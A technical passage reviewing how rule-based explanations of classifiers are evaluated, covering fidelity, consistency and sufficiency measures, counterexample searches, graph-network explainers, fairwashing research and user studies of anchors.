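Müller and colleagues count a rule set as sufficient if every class has at least one rule and precision is better than chance. This is a much weaker condition than the one for a sufficient conjunction. CFIRE failed to produce a sufficient rule set for 13 of the 700 networks, and Anchors with the same limit failed for 564. Without a limit, Anchors failed for 65 but used 2.2 times as many conjunctions on average. A rule set can pass this test with low precision. On one three-class dataset, CFIRE's average precision was only 0.44, and 48 of its 50 rule sets still passed.

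### A wrong rule with a fidelity of 98%

A rule can cover every case in a test set with balanced classes and still use the wrong feature. Suppose a new loan classifier uses only savings and grants the loan to everyone who has them. Most people with savings also have a steady job, and an explainer returns the rule "grant if the applicant has a steady job, otherwise deny".

| Steady job | Savings | Classifier | Rule | Applicants (of 100) |
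|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | grant | grant | 68 |
| no | no | deny | deny | 30 |
| yes | no | deny | grant | 1 |
| no | yes | grant | deny | 1 |

The rule agrees with the classifier on 98 of 100 applicants, including 68 of the 69 loans and 30 of the 31 refusals. But the classifier ignores whether an applicant has a job, and the rule is wrong whenever someone has a job but no savings, or savings but no job. If a refused applicant finds work and reapplies, still without savings, the classifier will refuse them again.

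More test data from the same population would only confirm the 98% fidelity score, but data from a different population would expose the error. If 40 of the next hundred applicants have savings but no job, and the other 60 have both or neither, fidelity on those hundred drops to 60%. A tester with access to the classifier can refute the rule without waiting for the population to change, by submitting one made-up applicant with a job and no savings.

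CFIRE produced a comparable case with a real network, the one that predicts blood donations. Müller and colleagues ran the program twice, with two different local explainers, LIME and Integrated Gradients. Both runs returned one conjunction per class:

| Local explainer | No donation if | Donation if | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | amount above 250 and up to 4,250 | recency above 1 and up to 4, and amount above 1,250 and up to 8,500 | 0.911 | 0.899 |
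| Integrated Gradients | recency above 0 and up to 23, and time above 2 and up to 98 | amount above 4,625 and up to 8,500 | 0.904 | 0.895 |

The scores are almost identical, but the rules use different features. For a person with a recency of 3, an amount of 4,500 and a time of 40, the first set predicts a donation and the second predicts none. One set must be wrong about the network's prediction for this person, but the scores don't show which.

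For inputs that the rules and the network classified the same way, Müller and colleagues also measured whether the rules used the features that the local explainer had marked as important for each input. With LIME, rules for one breast-tumour dataset had a precision of 0.96, but on average only 35% of the features in the applicable rules were among those LIME had marked. With Integrated Gradients, rules for a set of spam emails reached 99% on this measure but had a lower precision of 0.88. Rules can therefore have high precision even when most of their features are not ones the local explainer marked. The 35% does not prove that the tumour rules name irrelevant features, because LIME's explanations of the network may themselves be wrong.

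### Consistency and sufficiency

Anchors and LORE explain single predictions, so a tester must combine their rules into a classifier before computing a fidelity score. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) proposed two measures that don't require this step. Here, f is the classifier, e(x) is the explanation for input x, and μ is the distribution of inputs in actual use.

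- *Consistency* at x is the probability that f(x′) = f(x) when x′ comes from μ and receives the same explanation, so that e(x′) = e(x).
- *Sufficiency* at x is the probability that f(x′) = f(x) when x′ comes from μ and matches e(x), whatever explanation x′ itself receives.

Averaging over all x gives a score for the whole explainer. For an anchor, sufficiency is precision measured on real inputs rather than on altered copies of x. Sufficiency in this sense is a matter of degree, whereas a sufficient conjunction allows no exceptions.

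The original loan classifier granted loans to 55 of the 57 applicants with a steady job. Suppose an explainer gives the explanation "steady job" to those 55 and "past default" to the two who were refused. Everyone given the explanation "steady job" got the loan, so its consistency is 100%. Its sufficiency is 55/57, or 96.5%, because the two refused applicants also have a steady job.

Nonsense explanations can easily be consistent. An explainer could give all 65 successful applicants the explanation "you have a name" and all 35 refused ones "you have an address". Each explanation would go with exactly one class, so consistency would be 100%. But everyone has both a name and an address, so sufficiency would be 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%.

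Dasgupta and colleagues relate global consistency to guessing the class from the explanation alone. Suppose someone guesses at random, in proportion to how often each class goes with that explanation. The global consistency is the share of guesses that are correct. Always guessing the most common class for the explanation works at least as well, but they prove that this at most halves the errors.

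Neither measure would reveal the flaw in the job rule from the previous example. If the explanation is "steady job" for everyone who has one and "no steady job" for everyone else, consistency and sufficiency are both 96.1%. Neither measure uses the then-part of a rule, because both compare the classifier's outputs with one another. LORE occasionally names the wrong class for a single input. If an explainer did this in every rule, both scores would stay the same.

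Dasgupta and colleagues show the gap between the measures using a 38-year-old farm worker in the adult census data, whom the model put in the lower income class. With a precision threshold of 0.5, Anchors returned a rule that matched 7,438 test records. The model put 7,049 of them in the same class as the farm worker, so sufficiency was 95%. Anchors gave this explanation to 2,364 people, all in the lower class, so consistency was 100%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 produced a narrower rule that matched 1,690 records, with 35 exceptions. Sufficiency rose to 98%, but only 53 people received the new explanation.

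### When a test cannot measure the explanations

Dasgupta and colleagues estimate either score from a sample by comparing each input with the other sampled inputs that share or match its explanation. If there are none, the input scores zero. They tried this on a linear classifier for film reviews, with four methods that explain a prediction by highlighting words.

| Method | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
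|---|---|---|
| Word with the largest weight in the classifier | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| First word of the review | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All words of the review | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last row is an artefact of the estimate. A review's complete list of words determines this classifier's answer, so both true values are 1. But no two reviews in the test had the same words, so there were no matching reviews to compare.

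The same effect lowers the figures for Anchors by an unknown amount, so 0.61 does not mean that 39% of the matching reviews got another class. Dasgupta and colleagues report that 44% of the anchors were unique, which would allow a rough correction if their uniqueness figures were reliable. But they also report 50% for the largest-weight method, whose consistency could not have reached 0.69 if half of its explanations had scored zero.

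Their error bound depends on how often explanations repeat. With 1,000 test inputs and at most 100 different explanations, missing comparisons can lower the expected estimate by no more than about four percentage points. With 10,000 possible explanations, the bound guarantees nothing. In a test where decision trees served as their own explanations, both true scores were 1, but the estimate for a tree with 2,048 leaves reached 0.9 only after 4,300 inputs.

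If explanations never repeat, no amount of data is enough to measure their consistency or sufficiency. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explainers that, with probability 1, return identical explanations on every finite sample, although one has a consistency and sufficiency of 1 and the other of 0.5. Long, specific rules are therefore harder to test with data than short ones, even if they are more likely to be true.

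Both scores also change with μ. Dasgupta and colleagues randomly split the adult test data into two populations, giving each low earner a 75% chance of being in the first and each high earner a 75% chance of being in the second. Of the four explainers, Anchors had the highest consistency in the first population, at 0.934. SHAP, which assigns each feature a numerical contribution to the prediction, had the highest in the second, at 0.885. A bank that chose its explainer using last year's applicants could therefore have the wrong one for this year's. Dasgupta and colleagues advise checking an explainer on the population it will be used for before relying on it in practice.

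### Rules without an exception in the database

One way to try to avoid these problems is to accept only rules that hold for every available record. MinSetCover, a method by Cynthia Rudin and Yaron Shaposhnik, does this by returning a short rule with no exceptions in the database, so the rule's precision on those records is 100% by design.

Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, tested whether rules with that precision hold for all possible inputs. They explained 10,000 predictions of a decision tree trained on the adult data, then searched for possible inputs that matched each rule but that the tree put in the other class. They found such an input for 97.4% of MinSetCover's rules, and none of these counterexamples was among the database's 45,000 records. For Anchors the figure was about 87.0%, close to the 80.5% in the solver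 audit of boosted trees on the same data.

These percentages, like the audit's figure, count every rule with at least one exception among all combinations of feature values, including those that no real person has. But a rule can pass the database check simply because the people who would be exceptions to it are not in the records.

Geng and colleagues therefore look for exceptions outside the database while they build the rule. They use GeCo, a program that searches for *counterfactuals*, which are altered versions of an input that the classifier puts in the opposite class. If a rule is true for every possible input, every counterfactual must violate at least one of its conditions, so each counterfactual they find narrows down which conditions are missing.

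They illustrate this with a refused customer who is 50, has 4 accounts, an income of 500 and a debt of 10,000. The first candidate rule is "age at most 50 and at least 4 accounts, so deny". GeCo finds two altered customers who match it and would get the loan:

- one with 5 accounts and an income of 900
- one with an income of 600 and a debt of 2,000

The condition "income at most 500" excludes both. The program adds it and searches again with the longer rule. When GeCo finds no further counterfactual, the program accepts the rule.

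Geng and colleagues built two versions of this method. GeneticRuleCF uses a genetic algorithm to generate candidate rules, as LORE does to generate neighbours, while GreedyRuleCF always extends the shortest candidate. The table shows how often the final check found an exception to their rules.

| Dataset | Classifier | GeneticRuleCF | GreedyRuleCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults | Decision tree | none | none |
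| Adult | Decision tree | none | none |
| FICO credit risk | Two-layer neural network | 9% | 1% |
| Yelp reviews | Ten-layer neural network | 16% | 23% |

The Yelp figures come from only 100 explanations. All of these percentages are minimums because the search can miss exceptions, whereas a solver can prove that a rule has none. The final check also uses GeCo, the program that had already approved the rules during construction. It still found exceptions because its search is partly random and sometimes misses counterfactuals, especially for the neural networks. Exceptions that it consistently misses would not appear in the table. The clean result for the two decision trees is more credible because Geng and colleagues also ran 4,000 trials in which the classifier was itself a known rule, and both methods recovered that rule every time. When the known rule had six conditions, only 7.8% of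 Anchors' rules and 1.3% of MinSetCover's were true of the classifier.

A third version checks each rule against the database and 1,000 randomly generated inputs instead of using GeCo. On the credit card data, 37.6% of its rules had exceptions. Random inputs rarely fall in the small regions where a nearly correct rule fails, so adding them to a test set does not replace a targeted search.

### Scores for a formula the reader never sees

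In all these tests, the score applies to the rule that the reader gets, but this isn't true for some explainers of graph neural networks. Such a network can classify a whole molecule, with atoms as points and chemical bonds as connections. The explainers GraphTrail and GLGExplainer first group the patterns they find into abstract "concepts" and write a formula over them, then draw a molecular fragment to represent each concept. The reader sees the fragments, but the usual fidelity score measures only how well the formula over concepts predicts the class the network assigns.

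Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LogicXGNN*, a different group from the one that tested MinSetCover, propose to score the fragments themselves. Their *data-grounded fidelity* requires a search of each test molecule for the fragments that the rules mention. If exactly one class has a rule that the molecule satisfies, that class is the prediction. If no class or more than one does, the prediction counts as wrong. The score is

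sum of w(G) over molecules G that the rules predict correctly / sum of w(G) over all test molecules

where "correctly" means in agreement with the network, and the weight w(G) is larger for molecules in small classes. The score thus penalises both negative overlaps and uncovered inputs, and a small class can no longer disappear in the average.

The next table compares the two kinds of fidelity on Mutagenicity, a dataset of compounds that may cause mutations in bacteria, and BBBP, which records whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. A fragment is valid if it occurs in real molecules from the dataset.

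| Dataset | Explainer | Fidelity over concepts | Data-grounded fidelity | Valid fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | GLGExplainer | 62.2% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Mutagenicity | GraphTrail | 73.9% | 65.9% | 61.9% |
| Mutagenicity | LogicXGNN | not applicable | 81.4% | 100% |
| BBBP | GraphTrail | 97.2% | 50.0% | 0% |
| BBBP | LogicXGNN | not applicable | 85.3% | 100% |

*LogicXGNN* claims in its introduction that GraphTrail reaches a concept fidelity of 66% on Mutagenicity without producing a single chemically valid fragment. But the paper's results show that 66% is the data-grounded score and that most of the fragments are valid. On BBBP, however, none of GraphTrail's fragments are chemically valid, even though its formula agrees with the network on 97.2% of molecules.

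The 50.0% on BBBP is also what "never fraud" scores when both classes count equally. GraphTrail produces a rule for only one class. If the rule's fragments match no molecule, every molecule defaults to the other class, which is right for all of that class and wrong for all of the first.

A programming error is partly to blame. To draw a fragment, GraphTrail's code combines a list of atom types with a list of the connections between atoms, and it assumes that both lists have the same order. When they don't, it puts atoms in the wrong places, for example a hydrogen atom inside a ring. A comment in the published code marks this step as incorrect. GraphTrail's developers told Geng and colleagues that the error does not affect the fidelity score, because the score does not use the drawings. The formula may therefore still describe the network well, but a chemist has only the drawings to work with.

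GLGExplainer's rules for Mutagenicity use real molecular fragments, but they conflict. One fragment is part of a larger fragment that stands for the opposite class, so a molecule with the larger fragment can satisfy the rules for both classes. This helps explain how a fidelity score for two classes can fall to 39.0%, which is worse than random guessing. The rules give no usable answer for many molecules, and each of those counts as an error.

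LogicXGNN avoids invented fragments by starting from the data. It records the pattern of connections around each atom and combines it with a few yes/no values from the network's last hidden layer. A decision tree selects these values by finding which numbers in that layer separate the predicted classes, and at what thresholds. A second tree builds rules from the combined patterns, and further trees turn the hidden values into conditions on atoms and bonds, such as "exactly one oxygen here". Since the rules for all classes come from one tree, no molecule can satisfy two of them.

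The comparison favours LogicXGNN in two respects. Its patterns can match a molecule through these general conditions, whereas the other explainers need an exact copy of a drawn fragment. Geng and colleagues also report its best result across several tree depths, which inflates the score if they chose the depth using the test molecules. The 85.3% on BBBP does not show how much the results differed between classes. With only valid patterns allowed, the rules gave the right answer for 98.2% of one class and 47.9% of the other.

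LogicXGNN's only perfect fidelity scores come from two networks trained on artificial graphs. Both networks classified only 47.5% of those graphs correctly, probably because they put almost every graph in the same class. In that case, a single rule with no conditions would also have a fidelity of 100%.

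## Misleading rules and the people who read them

A rule that names a steady job when the classifier uses savings can reach a fidelity of 98% by accident. A company with something to hide can also search for such a rule on purpose. In 2019, two groups of researchers wrote programs that search for these rules, and one group tested the resulting rules on law students.

### Rule lists that look fairer than the model

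In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagine a company whose customers complain of discrimination and ask how it made its decisions. The company shows them a rule list (also called a decision list) instead of the real model. "Fairwashing" means creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values.

Their program, LaundryML, takes the model's decisions about the people who complained and looks for lists that minimise

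(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is 1 minus fidelity. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in how often the list gives them the favourable class. If the list grants loans to 60% of men and 40% of women, unfairness is 0.2. Raising β penalises unfairness more heavily, and raising λ does the same for long lists. The program returns 50 lists for each setting, so the company can choose the one that suits it.

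Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two random forests. One predicted income from the adult census data, and the other used criminal records from Florida to predict who would reoffend within two years. They chose the list with the highest fidelity among those at most half as unfair as the forest.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Unfairness of the forest | Unfairness of the list | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
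| Adult | gender | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica recidivism | race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The second list disguises the forest poorly because it contradicts the forest on a quarter of the decisions. Fidelity also tended to be slightly lower for people outside the group that complained. Still, an auditing tool that ranks features by influence gave misleading results in both cases. Gender fell from second place to last on the Adult dataset, and race fell from fifth to thirteenth on the criminal records.

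This kind of fairwashing requires the rule list to disagree with the model about some people. The unfairness measure depends only on the classes people receive, so a list that matched the model for everyone in the group would be as unfair as the model. Suppose a model grants loans to 30 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women. A list that differs only by granting loans to ten more women closes the gap, and its fidelity is 90% because it agrees with the model on 90 of the 100 people.

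One way to detect fairwashing, according to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), is to compare fidelity across groups. In the example, fidelity is 100% for men and 80% for women, which looks suspicious. But a list that denies five more men and grants five more women also closes the gap in approval rates, and this comparison would miss it because its fidelity is 90% for both groups. The paper notes that no method can rule out fairwashing completely.

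Aïvodji and colleagues also made lists for individuals, fitting each list to the tenth of the group most similar to that person. For each of 2,634 women in the adult data who had received the unfavourable prediction, they found a list that gave the same prediction as the forest and had zero unfairness among her neighbours. These conditions are easy to meet, because a list that gives everyone the unfavourable prediction satisfies both.

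### Rules that leave out race

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) construct explanations that hide which features a classifier uses, and they prove that this is possible even with 100% fidelity. Their proof uses two features that always have the same value, so the explanation can mention only the first even though the classifier uses only the second.

They also give a bound for features that are less closely related. Let d be the share of inputs on which two models disagree, B the classifier, and E its best explanation. Let B₊ be the closest classifier to B that avoids the forbidden features and uses the ones readers expect. The best explanation of B₊ that meets the same conditions, E₊, then satisfies

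d(E₊, B) ≤ d(E, B) + 2 × d(B₊, B) + ε

where ε is the fidelity to B₊ that the explanation loses by meeting those conditions. If d(E, B) and d(B₊, B) are both 1% and ε is 0.5%, the misleading explanation has a fidelity of at least 96.5%. B₊ can stay close to B if the remaining features reveal the forbidden one, as a postcode often reveals race.

Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts had released on bail. They asked 47 law students which of the 37 features a risk prediction should use. The students' top choices to leave out were race and gender, and their top choices to include were earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender but neither of the two preferred features. Its accuracy was 83.3%. One of its rules labels an African American defendant "risky" if he is male and does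 not pay rent.

The explainer normally searches for rules that score well on both fidelity and readability, where readable rules have, for example, few conditions and little overlap. To make it misleading, Lakkaraju and Bastani removed every candidate condition involving race or gender and added a reward for each preferred feature that appeared. Although the classifier does not use failures to appear in court, one resulting rule labels a person accused of a felony "risky" if they have failed to appear before and have at least one prior arrest.

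Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the trust study. Each saw either the classifier itself or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The instructions warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and failures to appear | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
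| The classifier itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups were small. The published figures, including a claim that trust rose 9.8 times, are consistent with 1 of 11 students expressing trust in the classifier group and 8 of 9 in the group for the last explanation. With those counts, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.2% to 41% and 52% to 99.7%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between 70% and 88% is about one student, too few to show that adding the preferred features increased trust. The students had also helped choose the forbidden features, which may have primed them to look for race and gender.

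Two newer studies also find that explanations can raise trust, although neither tested rules about a classifier. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports a crowdsourced experiment on whether filler in an explanation can make a biased model seem fair and useful. According to the title, the filler led to unjustified support for such models. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), rules that explained an optimisation program raised the average trust score from 56.4 to 59.9, a modest gain given standard deviations of 8 to 10 points.

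Both 2019 constructions show that an explanation can have a high fidelity score and still mislead people. They don't show how often this happens with explainers built without that aim, because the researchers designed their programs to produce a flattering result. Even the explanation that disclosed race came from a search that rewarded mentions of race, so the experiment doesn't show which features a neutral search would have chosen. An explainer that wasn't designed to mislead could still leave out race by accident, for example if someone had deleted the race column from the data it received. A tester who can query the classifier can check whether it uses race by submitting pairs of defendant records that differ only in race.

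### Whether anchors help people predict a model

If a rule explains a classifier well, someone who has read the rule should be able to predict the classifier's answers. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students browsed ten predictions without explanations, then predicted the model's output for ten new inputs. They did this again with ten new inputs after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing a second. They could choose "I don't know", and were told to answer only if they were very confident.

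| Explanations seen | Adult: answered, correct when answered | Recidivism: answered, correct when answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6%, 54.8% | 63.5%, 83.1% |
| One from LIME | 89.2%, 68.3% | 55.4%, 98.1% |
| One anchor | 43.1%, 100% | 24.6%, 97.8% |
| Two from LIME | 78.5%, 89.9% | 63.1%, 72.9% |
| Two anchors | 62.3%, 87.4% | 45.4%, 95.8% |

With anchors, the students were usually right when they answered. They were also faster, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the adult dataset after one anchor, compared with 28.5 seconds after one LIME explanation. In a similar test with a model that answers questions about pictures, precision was 93.0% and 98.9% with an anchor, and 61.5% and 68.4% without an explanation.

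But the students answered far fewer questions. Multiplying the two figures in each cell of the results table gives the approximate share of all test inputs that students predicted correctly. On recidivism, this was 53% without an explanation and 24% with one anchor. On adult, it was 44% without an explanation, 43% with one anchor and 61% with one LIME explanation. A single anchor therefore mainly helped students recognise when they didn't know the answer. The table gives no margins of error for precision, and each anchor figure for these two datasets comes from only about 130 questions.

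Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, removed the "I don't know" option. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates about two neural networks, one that classified film reviews and one trained on the adult data. In the forward test, students studied examples, predicted the network's output for new inputs, studied the same examples with explanations, and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with its prediction and predicted the network's output for an altered version, before and after seeing an explanation of the original prediction. Hase and Bansal chose the forward inputs so that the network was right on half of them, which kept students from succeeding by guessing the true label.

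| Responses from students who saw anchors | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, both tests | +1.7 | −7.7 to 11.1 |
| Adult, both tests | +5.0 | −3.6 to 13.6 |
| Forward test, both datasets | +0.9 | −9.6 to 11.3 |
| Counterfactual test, both datasets | +5.7 | −2.3 to 13.6 |

The last two rows regroup the responses from the first two. Every interval includes both zero and a gain of more than ten points, so the study found no clear benefit from anchors but did not rule out a useful one. LIME did improve accuracy on the adult data, by 11.3 ± 8.8 points.

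Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct answers. This is a reason to be cautious about the 2018 study's poll, in which 24 of 26 students said they would be more precise with anchors.

A larger, more recent experiment suggests that the benefit of rules depends on the data. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 340 people predict a neural network's outputs using a decision tree, a table of weights, or both. Unlike anchors, each tree described the whole model. Rules helped most with mushrooms, where the relationship between features and class was less linear, and weights helped most with wines. People were significantly less accurate when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them. In an earlier round of interviews, one participant remembered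 a threshold of 0.72 as 0.56. Hase and Bansal's forward test also relied on memory, which may have hidden some of the benefit of anchors.

### Why readers apply a rule too widely

Ribeiro and colleagues expected anchors to prevent this mistake. A reader of a LIME explanation can't tell which other inputs it applies to, whereas an anchor lists its conditions. But an anchor doesn't include the neighbourhood in which the program measured its precision, so a reader who applies "steady job, so grant" only to people with steady jobs can still find an exception.

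The 2018 figures may be a sign that students applied anchors to inputs the rules didn't cover. In tests with simulated readers, the average anchor covered 8% to 11% of the inputs in the adult dataset, depending on the model, yet students who had seen one anchor answered 43% of the questions. They may instead have seen unusually broad anchors or relied on the predictions they had browsed earlier. All their answers were correct, so if they did stretch the rule, it did no harm at first. After seeing a second anchor, they answered more questions, and their precision fell to 87.4%.

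People can also draw conclusions from the absence of a rule's condition. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review began "A teary film" and had two later words replaced. The anchor can't be used to predict the label of this review, because its condition is sufficient but not necessary for a positive prediction. A reader who confused the two would predict "negative" and happen to be right. The same reasoning fails for the rule "job and savings, so grant", because the loan classifier also accepts applicants without a job if they have savings and no default.

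*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with language models' explanations of their own answers. When a follow-up question changed a condition that the explanation didn't address, participants were often unsure what the model would answer.

People may be more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from explanations that are easy to understand. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people to judge statements about four kinds of explanation. Some statements followed from the explanation, and others went beyond it. People drew unsupported conclusions most often from the two kinds they understood best, feature importance and a picture of the decision boundary. Those who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits. The study didn't include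 local rules, but short rules are also easy to read, so they could plausibly have the same effect.

### Stating the scope and showing exceptions

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit decision. When an explanation lacked the information they wanted, participants often filled the gap with their own assumptions, and giving them more explanations through a dashboard or a chatbot did not reliably fix this. The researchers then built a chatbot that points out when a question goes beyond the current explanation, explains why, and supplies another explanation that can answer it. In a test with 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. The test used feature importance and plots of how a prediction changes with one feature, so we can only guess whether the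 result extends to rules. For the rule "steady job, so grant", a comparable notice would state that the rule covers 57 of the last 100 applicants and gives no answer for the other 43.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested a remedy by letting six of their law students ask the explainer for separate rules by race or gender. Only one of the six trusted the classifier. The result is encouraging, but with six people the 95% confidence interval for the share who trust it runs from 0.4% to 64%.

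The evidence on counterexamples is weaker still. Hase and Bansal tested one method that showed students a series of small edits that reversed the prediction. Students' accuracy changed by −1.9 points (±13.3) on film reviews and +5.3 points (±10.1) on the adult data. Combining the final edits with an anchor, a LIME explanation and a similar example didn't clearly help either.

Those edits show how to change a prediction, but the edited input need not match the anchor. A counterexample to an optimistic rule must match the rule's conditions, and Hase and Bansal did not test whether showing one helps. The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which measured the share of language-model answers judged correct by people that were actually wrong. This share was lowest when people saw both the merits and the faults of an answer. For the bank,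 the equivalent would be printing "steady job, so grant" next to the profile of a refused applicant who has a steady job.
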